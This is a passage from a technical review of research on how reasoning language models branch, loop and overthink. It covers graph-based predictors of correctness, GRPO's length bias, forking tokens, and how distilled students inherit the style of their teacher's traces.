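Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the shape of the tree predicts if the answer is correct. They used a graph neural network, a model that updates its description of each node using the nodes connected to it. The network received five numbers for each node: the position of the thought in the trace, its depth, the tokens used so far, the number of branches below it and the number of nodes so far at the same depth. Each connection was labeled with its type from stage 4. The input did not include the text of the reasoning. After two rounds of updates, the network averaged the node descriptions and predicted whether the answer was right or wrong.

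For each combination of model and benchmark, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared the network with a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that used only the length of the response. The results below are for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic and professional subjects.

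| Benchmark | Correct predictions from length (%) | Correct predictions from tree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| GPQA | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 72.4 |

The tree improved predictions by an average of 5.6 percentage points across five models and all the test sets. Each test used about 400 responses, so the standard error is about 2 points. The improvement on LiveCodeBench could therefore be due to chance, unlike the one on MMLU-Pro.

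The improvement may not come entirely from branching, because tree shapes also depend on the question. Jiang and colleagues' network correctly identified whether a tree came from MATH or GPQA 83.5% of the time, while length alone was no better than guessing. MMLU-Pro mixes many subjects, so the network's predictions may partly depend on a question's subject or difficulty. The logistic regression was also a much simpler model that used only one number as input.

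Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of differences between questions. Jiang and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer difficult LiveCodeBench problems ten times each, and the network selected the response with the highest-scoring tree. This gave 61.5% correct, against 56.9% for selecting the shortest response. The percentages are consistent with a set of 65 problems, in which case the difference would be only three problems. On difficult MATH problems, the same method reached 66.0%, against 80.4% for taking the most common answer. Weighting the votes for each answer by tree score raised accuracy to 82.5% for this model but made no difference for QwQ-32B. The shape of the tree therefore gives some information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the question, though apparently not much.

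### Too much and too little branching

To find out what the network had learned, Jiang and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a method that identifies the parts of a graph with the most influence on a prediction. They sorted the influential parts of wrong responses into four patterns:

- Over-branching: many explorations or checks start from a single node.
- Step redundancy: many thoughts cover the same step of the sketch.
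- Direct reasoning: the path runs from one step to a much deeper one with hardly any branches.
- Skipped thinking: the path jumps over several steps without working them out.

The first two patterns involve too much activity in one place, and the last two involve too little. Jiang and colleagues counted all four patterns in 100 wrong responses from three tasks and concluded that both excessive and insufficient branching are associated with wrong answers. If so, a method that only suppresses branching could replace errors linked to excessive branching with errors linked to insufficient branching.

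The evidence for individual patterns is weaker than the evidence that shape helps prediction. A pattern may be common in wrong responses only because it is common in all responses, and counting it only in wrong responses can't rule that out. Over-branching also includes repeated checks, so it covers more than proposing ideas without developing them. GNNExplainer explains the network's predictions, which may rest on features that accompany the cause of an error but don't contribute to it.

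A later study, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding in both directions. It replaced the tree with a graph in which a step can depend on several earlier ones. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so a tree can't represent a step that combines two results, such as a check that 24 divisors minus 6 odd ones leaves 18. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged each pair of steps and labelled any connection with a type and a strength. Long traces require many judgements, since 100 steps make 4,950 pairs.

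Banfi and colleagues' graph-based predictor correctly judged whether R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had answered GPQA questions correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 62.9% for LCoT2Tree and 57.6% for a predictor based on length. For the other two models in the study, it was about 2 percentage points ahead of LCoT2Tree. When it correctly identified a right answer, it relied most on the first fifth or quarter of the trace, where the language model usually planned its work. For wrong answers, it relied more on steps in the middle that drew on many earlier ones. Early steps in correct traces often led to several others, while incorrect traces more often began as simple chains.

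When several connections lead out of one step, however, the model can be either dividing a problem into parts, all of which it needs, or listing alternatives, only one of which it needs. Early planning is mostly dividing, so its association with right answers doesn't show that proposing many alternatives helps. The shape of a graph also doesn't show whether its steps are true. A version of the network trained to judge single steps identified about two-thirds of the redundant ones but only 7–8% of those with errors. Graphs can also be used for other counts, such as the share of steps in failed branches, which *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* calls the Failed-Step Fraction.

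### Graphs from hidden states

All of these measures start from the text. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) instead used hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer. They cut traces into steps at line breaks and averaged the hidden states within each step, usually at a layer nine-tenths of the way through the model. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps from all questions into 200 groups with similar averages. For example, one group contained multiplications, another additions, and another remarks beginning with "Wait". Each group became a node, so each trace became a path from group to group.

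Minegishi and colleagues measured three properties of these paths. A cycle occurs when the path leaves a node and later returns to it. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two connected nodes, where the length of a connection is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The third property is the small-world index:

small-world index = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

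Here C measures how often the neighbours of a node are also connected to each other, and L is the average length of the shortest routes between nodes. The other two values are the expected values for a random graph of the same size. A high index means that the nodes form tight clusters but remain easy to reach from one another.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek-AI made from Qwen2.5-32B, scored higher than that model on all three properties and had about five cycles per trace. Among four distilled models of different sizes, the largest had both the widest diameter and the highest accuracy on AIME 2024. Diameters also grew when Minegishi and colleagues trained a model on an improved version of a small set of traces. The improved set had given better AIME results than the original, 56.7% against 50.0%, but this is a difference of two problems out of 30.

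These results do not show that more branching improves accuracy. A node represents a kind of step rather than an idea, so a direct solution that multiplies, adds and multiplies again contains a cycle even though it never changes approach. Longer traces also have more opportunities to form cycles and reach distant nodes, and larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their graphs. One distilled model with 14 billion parameters had a cycle in every AIME trace, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute partly to switching back and forth between languages.

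Minegishi and colleagues suggest that redundant cycles may correspond to overthinking and overly wide exploration to underthinking. But they also associate cycles and large diameters with better performance. The same measurement could therefore come from a productive search or a hasty one, and distinguishing them would require examining the content of the steps.

Hidden states address the doubt that the text may not reflect the computation behind the answer. A model could write out alternatives after its answer is already fixed, or discard an alternative without writing it down. Word counts, labels and trees would be misleading in either case. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) examines the computation behind individual steps more directly. On GSM8K, graphs of that computation visibly differed between correct and incorrect steps, although the two groups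 overlapped. This is evidence about errors within steps, but to find out whether a written branch affects the answer, researchers have to change the trace and check whether the answer changes.

### Whose traces can researchers read?

The measures require different levels of access. Those based on hidden states require running the model, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models. Those based on keywords, labels or trees require the full text of the reasoning. If a developer reveals only the number of thinking tokens, as OpenAI did with o1, outsiders can measure length but not branching.

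A summary keeps only some of the information about branching in a full trace. A summary of the divisor trace might mention that the model considered several methods, rejected a rule about halves and then counted the even divisors directly. That would show the self-correction but not the number of proposals. Any count taken from a summary also depends on what the summariser included, so it isn't comparable with a count from a full trace.

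Findings from DeepSeek's models may not apply widely. Jiang and colleagues also analysed two closed models with readable traces, ByteDance's Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. Both changed thoughts less often on MATH and produced simpler trees than DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions. The word list is unlikely to explain the difference, because the tool split the two closed models' traces at a longer list of expressions, which should have produced more thoughts.

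Given trees from MATH problems, Jiang and colleagues' network distinguished R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from Grok 93% of the time, but from its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, only 68% of the time. Some of that gap may come from how the tool split the traces rather than from the distilled model's resemblance to its teacher, because the two DeepSeek models shared a word list and Grok had a different one.

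## Why do reasoning models branch so much?

Researchers have looked for causes in the reward, in the algorithm that uses rewards to update the model, and in how the model picks tokens. Most of their explanations concern the length of traces. To explain branching, researchers also have to show why a model turns to a new idea instead of continuing with the old one or stopping.

### Does the reward favour endless reasoning?

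Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, argue that an outcome reward makes overthinking the best strategy because it ignores length, and they offer a theorem to prove it. Their simplified picture of reasoning has four parts:

- K is the number of successful steps that a problem requires.
- At each step, the model advances, idles or stops. An advance succeeds with probability p and then counts as one of the K steps. Idling adds text without progress, and stopping produces the answer.
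- T is the step at which the model stops.
- The reward is 1 if the model has made at least K successful advances by then, and 0 otherwise.

Training maximises

average reward − λ × average T

where λ is the cost of a step. With a pure outcome reward, λ is zero. According to the theorem, no strategy with a finite average T is optimal in that case.

In the proof, Zhai and colleagues start with any strategy that has a finite average length. It makes a finite number of attempts, M, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^M, which is never zero. They then construct a second strategy that copies the first, except that where the first would stop with fewer than K successes, the second keeps advancing until it has K. The second strategy succeeds with probability 1, so it beats the first.

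However, the second strategy also has a finite average length. Each success takes 1/p attempts on average, so K successes take K/p. If K is 3 and p is 0.5, a model that advances until its third success and then stops needs six attempts on average, and it always earns the reward. No strategy can do better, so the theorem as stated is false. Its error is the claim that every finite strategy sometimes fails, which assumes that the number of attempts is independent of their results. Here the number depends on the results, because the model stops only after its third success.

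A weaker version holds for a model that can't tell whether its steps have succeeded, because one more attempt always raises its chance of success. With the same K and p, the chance of at least three successes is 66% after 6 attempts, 95% after 10 and 99.98% after 20, so the benefit soon becomes tiny. A model that recognises a finished solution earns the same reward whether it stops at once or generates another 5,000 unneeded tokens, so the outcome reward permits long traces without favouring them. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since they can check some results but not others.

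Zhai and colleagues also assume that extra steps never do harm. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse a theoretical setting in which they can. When a model reasons for longer than the traces it learned from, its errors may accumulate or grow, making the result worse. Zhai and colleagues also treat all advances as alike, so their theory does not distinguish twenty attempts at one approach from one attempt at each of twenty approaches. Because the theory contains no branches, even a corrected theorem would explain only the length of reasoning.

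Outcome rewards don't always favour longer traces. R1-Zero's responses grew during training on them, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such training often shortens responses considerably, even without a penalty for length. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues trained four open-weight reasoning models with a standard algorithm, and the average response became shorter for every model on all four benchmarks in their main comparison. Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2024 fell from 15,920 tokens to 10,573, while its accuracy hardly changed (73.2% before, 72.8% after). In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of training reduced responses to almost nothing. The starting point may matter, since Huang and colleagues' models already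 wrote long traces and had more to cut.

### How much of a trace is redundant?

Zhai and colleagues' measurements don't depend on the theorem. They cut each correct trace after its first k steps and made the model answer immediately. If k* is the smallest k that gives the correct answer and N is the number of steps in the full trace, then

redundancy = 1 − k*/N

They applied this to 1,880 correct traces from four models on GSM8K and MATH500. Average redundancy ranged from 61% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 to 93% for QwQ-32B on GSM8K. On the hardest level of MATH500, it was still between 46% and 85%. In six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the opening step was enough for at least half the traces.

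One DeepSeek-R1 trace had 86 steps, but the first was enough to answer the question. The question gave the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asked for a + b, which is 0. In the other 85 steps, DeepSeek-R1 derived this answer again in about a dozen ways and considered whether the logarithm was natural or base 10 and whether the expression might mean the logarithm of 2 to base x. These steps contain a lot of branching, but the measure would give the same score to 85 identical checks.

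A trace can also have high redundancy even if its early steps hadn't reached the answer. Zhai and colleagues' definition starts at k = 1, so it doesn't test whether a model that answers correctly after one step could have done so after none. In another of their examples, about seating people around a table, the first of 141 steps only set up the calculation, and most of the work was still to be done. Taking the smallest successful k also gives a long trace many chances of a lucky guess. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same partial traces instead, the redundancy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH500 fell from 91% to 31%.

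The figures also can't show that the reward causes the branching. Zhai and colleagues say that all four models come from training that ignores length, so there is no comparison model whose training takes length into account.

### A length bias in the training algorithm

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that scored R1-Zero's attempts against their group, applies a response's advantage to every token in it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that text added after a correct answer therefore gets the same credit as the reasoning that led to the answer.

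Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a further problem, which comes from a division in the formula. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update and a factor that is the same for the whole group, GRPO gives each token

token weight = advantage of the response / number of tokens in the response

A negative weight makes the token less likely in future, and a positive one makes it more likely. The table shows this for a penalty or reward of 1.

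| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Long and wrong | −1 | 10,000 | −0.0001 |
| Short and correct | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Long and correct | +1 | 10,000 | +0.0001 |

The long wrong response gets only a tenth of the penalty per token, so training suppresses it less than the short one. Among correct responses, training reinforces the short one more strongly. GRPO therefore favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. This may be one reason why the already capable models in Huang and colleagues' study began to give shorter responses.

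Liu and colleagues corrected this with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the length of the response. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, responses grew longer with both methods as rewards rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter without reducing accuracy. GRPO's formula may therefore explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses.

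Another variant, *DAPO* (2025), divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens from long and short responses again count equally. Liu and colleagues also found this bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. PPO is an older algorithm whose formula has no such bias, but the implementations divided by the length of the response anyway.

This bias explains long wrong answers, but it is not directly connected to branching. The weight per token is the same whether a 10,000-token failure contains twenty abandoned ideas or one calculation repeated twenty times. Wrong traces contain far more switches than correct ones, so a weak penalty on long failures may have helped the switching persist. But Liu and colleagues compared lengths rather than numbers of thoughts, so this is only a guess.

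Models can have the habit of branching before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek-AI trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, and it reconsidered its work in many of its responses. In one it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, though not necessarily with better results. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that the internal patterns behind backtracking already exist in base models and that later training mostly changes when a model uses them. A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's reasoning traces may also learn the teacher's habit of branching.

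Hu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model produces across separate attempts, while supervised fine-tuning widens it. A model with a narrow range can still branch heavily within each attempt. For example, it could try the same six ideas every time and change direction five times in each attempt.

### Decision points in the text

Whatever training has done, each change of direction happens at some particular token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

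H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, H is about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 1.39 when four are.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was nearly certain what to write. Only 20% were above 0.672, which is close to a coin toss between two words. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The paper calls the uncertain ones forking tokens, because different choices can send the reasoning in different directions.

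In the divisor trace, a real model might face such a choice after finding the total of 24. The word "So" could lead it to subtract the odd divisors, and "Another" could lead it to a new method. Even a small chance of abandoning an idea at each choice adds up. Suppose a model must make 40 such choices to finish an idea, with a 2% chance of switching to something else at each one. The chance that it finishes is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Actual probabilities vary with the context, but the example shows how a model can drop a good idea without having found a fault in it.

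Forks explain branching more directly than the reward or the length bias does, but they don't explain why models are so likely to leave an idea. Many forks also start no new branch, because a word such as "thus" normally continues the current one.

The randomness at forks is also useful. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its sampling more random. Wang, Yu and colleagues varied temperature separately for forking tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forks worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense. Making a model's choices less random at every fork would therefore probably reduce its accuracy.

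They then trained three base models with DAPO in two ways, updating on all tokens or on only the 20% with the highest entropy. The table shows accuracy and average response length on AIME 2024.

| Base model | All tokens | Forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8%, 9,644 tokens | 63.5%, 12,198 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2%, 7,945 tokens | 50.4%, 11,814 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3%, 6,885 tokens | 34.6%, 9,494 tokens |

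Training on forks alone lengthened the responses of all three models, and the two larger models also became clearly more accurate. At least for those two, then, some of the extra length came with better reasoning. The study reports response lengths but not the number of approaches in each response, so we can't tell how much of the extra length was branching.

In a separate analysis of Qwen3-14B, training with DAPO left most forks in the same places as in the base model and raised entropy most where it was already high. This may partly reflect DAPO's design, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further in each update than GRPO normally does. Hu and colleagues note that basic reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. Whether training makes a model more uncertain at its forks therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

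### Why models go round in circles

Sometimes a model repeatedly returns to an idea it has left. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which models repeat the same text. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

At a temperature of zero, where a model always writes its most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its AIME responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. The student looped in 51% of responses on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly wouldn't loop much more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. They propose two ways such errors could cause loops.

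In the first, the right step is hard to identify. Suppose that the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn because it is the same move everywhere. The correct step depends on the problem, and if the student can't distinguish it from four others, it divides the 70% among all five:

probability of each possible next step = 0.7/5 = 0.14

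probability of going back = 0.3

Going back is now the most probable single move, and at a temperature of zero the student makes it every time.

Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small language model from scratch to find its way through graphs with five paths leading from a junction. At a temperature of zero, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. Higher temperatures broke most of the loops, but the model still hadn't learned the right path. When the training examples included some wrong turns, its routes at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

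This could also explain some branching. When a model can't identify the next step, moves that fit almost anywhere, such as restating a fact or starting over, become relatively more probable. Writing "alternatively" may be another such move. If so, a model would tend to leave a viable branch when the next step is hard to find. Pipis and colleagues didn't test this, and their graphs are much simpler than mathematics, but it is the only cause considered so far that would explain why a model leaves an idea at a particular point.

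The second way doesn't require a difficult step. In another version of the task, all five paths were equally good guesses, and the teacher chose among them at random and started over after each wrong one. The student learned roughly the right probabilities, but it slightly preferred some paths, and these preferences persisted. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At a temperature of zero, it kept re-entering the same paths and was right 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures.

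OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, then started over and repeated the mistake several times. A count of backtracking would include every restart, although the model never tried anything new. In the graph task, the loops disappeared when the training examples encouraged wider exploration by favouring paths not yet tried.

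The reward probably isn't the main cause of loops. Pipis and colleagues could compare a model before and after reinforcement learning in only one family, Microsoft's Phi-4, where both versions looped about equally often.

### Stop signals that sampling misses

The surviving version of Zhai and colleagues' theorem needs a model that can't tell when it has finished. Huang and colleagues present evidence that models do carry some information about this. In three small models, they first confirmed that more than half of the sampled MATH500 responses continued well past the first appearance of the correct answer. They then replaced ordinary sampling, which commits to one token at a time, with a search that keeps several partial traces and scores each as a whole:

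score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token of the trace. The search extends each partial trace with its most probable next tokens, keeps the traces with the highest scores, and ends when the end-of-thinking marker appears among the candidates. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the same search with a score based only on the newest token. The results below are for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 MATH500 problems.

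| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search, scoring the whole trace | 92% | 2,609 |
| Search, scoring the newest token | 79% | 2,129 |

When a wide search scored whole traces, the marker that closes a trace consistently ranked first as soon as it appeared among the candidates. It ranked lower when the search scored only the newest token, and many traces then ended too soon. The model therefore gives a high probability to stopping at the end of certain short, accurate traces, but ordinary sampling often misses those traces because one less likely choice at a fork can lead away from them.

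Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop thinking, which goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The search finds a different, shorter trace, but it doesn't show that a model in the middle of an overlong trace has a signal that it is finished. The gain in accuracy over ordinary sampling is also only eight problems. As an explanation, the result applies mainly to length, particularly to reasoning that continues after a correct answer, because Huang and colleagues didn't count how often the traces changed approach.

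They also used a step-by-step version of the search during training to supply two of the eight responses in each group. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then averaged 6,422 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 55.3%, compared with 8,424 tokens and 52.5% after plain GRPO. Zhai and colleagues had argued that any remedy must replace the pure outcome reward, for example by adding a length penalty or by also rewarding each verified advance. This method kept the same outcome reward, although GRPO's division by length would have reinforced the shorter correct responses more strongly.

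## Do models inherit branching from the traces they are trained on?

Li and colleagues trained the same student models on traces from two teacher models, one of which branches much more than the other, to test whether students inherit a teacher's tendency to branch and whether this is harmful.

### Same problems, two teachers

The researchers collected about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems from public datasets. Two teacher models, gpt-oss-120b and R1-0528 (an updated version of DeepSeek-R1), each attempted the problems. The researchers kept only traces that were under 32,000 tokens and ended in the right answer, so every student model learned from correct solutions to the same problems. The students were four base models, which had gone through only general pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned each one once on each teacher's traces.

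The table shows the student models' average accuracy on five tests: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME (a harder set in a similar style) and HMMT25 (from a 2025 mathematics tournament).

| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% | 4.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% | 5.3 |

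All four students did better with traces from gpt-oss-120b, the teacher that branches less. For the three Qwen models, MATH500 scores differed by less than a point between the two teachers, so nearly all of the difference came from the harder tests.

A student that branches a lot also writes a lot, and it may score badly only because it runs out of tokens. Li and colleagues therefore raised the token limit from 32,000 to 96,000 for three of the students. The average score of the Qwen2.5-7B student trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, about what the same model trained on gpt-oss-120b traces had scored with 32,000 tokens. The lower limit had clearly reduced its score, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the students trained on gpt-oss-120b traces stayed ahead at the higher limit too. Li and colleagues also trained two of the students for longer, and that didn't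 close the gap either.

### Why the worse students had the lower loss

During fine-tuning, a student predicts each token of the teacher's trace, and the training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the actual token. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's traces and at about 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 78% and 55% per token. The students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did worse on the tests, even though a lower loss usually suggests that a student is learning its material well.

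Li and colleagues attribute this to dilution. After training, the student predicted about three quarters of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's traces with a loss below 0.1, and many of these tokens were routine calculation. The high losses were concentrated in words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus". For a sample of these words, the average loss was similar for both teachers, at 1.53 and 1.78. DeepSeek-R1's traces have a lower average loss mainly because these words make up a smaller share of their tokens.

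A rough calculation shows how large that effect can be. If every token is either hard, with the average loss just given, or easy, with a loss of 0.05, then

share of hard tokens = (overall loss − 0.05) / (loss of hard tokens − 0.05)

With overall losses of 0.25 and 0.6, about 13% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens would be hard, compared with 32% of gpt-oss-120b's.

Comparing losses on two different texts mostly shows which text is easier to predict, so the result is less paradoxical than it first appears. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, also found a low loss on DeepSeek-R1's traces when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. They attributed it to similar traces in the model's earlier training. That can't be the main reason in Li and colleagues' study, since Llama3.1 and Qwen2.5 both came out before DeepSeek-R1.

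### What the students copied

DeepSeek-R1's labelled traces contain more proposals than gpt-oss-120b's, and a proposal is more likely to be followed directly by another (a probability of 0.53 against 0.34). Li and colleagues labelled the students' solutions to AIME 2024 in the same way, and found that this probability was 12% higher for the Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 than for the one trained on gpt-oss-120b. Llama3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. Both versions of each student started from the same base model, so the difference must come from the traces. It is smaller than the difference between the teachers, although the teachers and students weren't solving the same problems.

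Students copy length more closely. In Shmidman and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 15,500 tokens per response and gpt-oss-120b about 3,500. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces generated roughly four times as many tokens as students trained on gpt-oss-120b's. Further training can also reverse the effect. Nemotron-Nano had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but after training on gpt-oss-120b's it used 7,980 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, compared with 20,179 after further training on DeepSeek-R1's.

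Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, directly changed how often the traces switch thoughts. At each point where a correct trace moves to a new thought, their program has a model make two attempts to continue the old one instead. The program blocks words like "wait" and "alternatively", but only in the first step of each attempt. If an attempt reaches the right answer in fewer steps than the original did, it replaces the rest of the trace. The table shows the average number of switching words in the training traces and in the reasoning of a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on them.

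| Source of the traces | In the training traces | In the student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 35.3 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rewritten | 10.4 | 70.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 85.9 | 229.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rewritten | 32.7 | 183.2 |

Removing 71% of the switching words from DeepSeek-R1's traces reduced the student's use of them by only 12%. Removing 62% from the other source's traces reduced it by 20%. Students also used at least twice as many of these words as appeared in their training traces.

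The test problems may have been harder than the training problems. The training traces were also all correct, whereas a student's wrong attempts tend to be long and full of switches. Copying errors of the kind that Pipis and colleagues blame for looping could also contribute. Fine-tuning, unlike preference training against switching, doesn't show a student what to avoid. Whatever the reason, a student's branching depends on much more than the amount of branching in its training data.

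Students can also learn the vocabulary of exploration without learning to explore usefully. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an experiment that shuffled the steps of each training trace. The more the researchers shuffled, the further accuracy fell, but the students still wrote long responses and used even more reasoning keywords than a student trained on traces in the right order.

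### Deleting steps at random

Students may pick up a teacher's style without being harmed by it, so Li and colleagues tested for harm in three ways. First, they randomly deleted 10% of the steps from every training trace and trained the students again. They expected the gaps to do more damage to a tight chain of deductions than to a trace full of branches that lead nowhere.

The students trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces lost much more accuracy than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, which lost little and improved on a few tests. The contrast held when Li and colleagues deleted 20% or 30% of the steps for Qwen3-8B. The largest improvement they mention for the 20% version, a relative gain of 5% on BeyondAIME, is just over one percentage point.

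This is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1's traces contain more redundancy, but redundancy isn't the same as branching. A typical DeepSeek-R1 trace has 260 steps, so removing a random 10% would delete about 16 deductions, nine proposals and one check or reversal. A typical gpt-oss-120b trace would lose about eight deductions. DeepSeek-R1's traces therefore survived the loss of about twice as many deductions, which suggests that they repeat much ordinary calculation too.

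Other experiments show that it matters which steps are removed. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained two student models on only 1,000 traces, shortened in different ways. Scores are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500.

| Training traces | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.5% | 63.9% |
| Beginning and end only | 75.2% | 64.5% |
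| Same number of steps, chosen at random | 70.9% | 58.2% |

Here random deletion did hurt, perhaps because the students had so few traces to learn from. Cutting out the middle of the traces, where Hwang and colleagues often saw repeated checks and backtracking, did not hurt. It is less clear whether it helped, because most of the larger model's gain comes from AIME 2024, where the scores are consistent with a difference of four answers out of 90.

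More direct traces aren't always better, either. When Hwang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 condense the traces to their essential content, the larger student's average fell to 60.1%. They suggest that condensing disrupts the wording and structure of the reasoning. *LIMOPro* (2025) reports better results from estimating the importance of each step and removing only the least important ones. Students trained on the pruned traces gave shorter answers and were at least as accurate.

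### Removing the traces that branch most

For their second test, Li and colleagues removed whole traces from the DeepSeek-R1 set. They chose them using the two easily computed measures of branching described earlier: the share of steps with a branching word, and the proportion of extra steps compared with gpt-oss-120b's trace for the same problem.

As a control, they also kept only the traces with the most branching words. In a third condition, they removed the longest traces regardless of branching. The number of training steps stayed the same throughout, so students with a smaller set trained on each trace more often. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests.

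| DeepSeek-R1 traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| Without the 10% with most extra steps | 58.9% | 51.1% | 57.9% |
| Without the 20% with most extra steps | 58.4% | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Without the 10% with most branching words | 58.2% | 51.3% | 58.5% |
| Without the 20% with most branching words | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
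| Half with fewest branching words | 59.6% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Half with most branching words | 56.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The comparison between the two halves is the most informative because they are the same size and share no traces. Students trained on the half with fewer branching words scored higher in every column, by 3.4, 2.4 and 5.3 points. Every filter against branching raised the average, and every control lowered it. The individual gains are small enough that chance differences between training runs could matter, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent direction.

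The gains are less consistent in size. Removing 20% of traces by extra steps always helped less than removing 10%. For Qwen2.5-7B with the larger budget, making the word filter stricter reduced the gain from 3.6 points to 0.9. Stricter filters discard more problems, which could offset the benefit. The largest improvements on single tests, 5.1 points on AIME 2025 and 5.5 on BeyondAIME, are the best of 75 comparisons, so they probably overstate the effect.

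Removing the longest traces reduced accuracy considerably, so the branching filters probably did not work by shortening the training data, especially since they removed few of the longest traces. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the length filter probably removed many of the problems that the students could learn most from.

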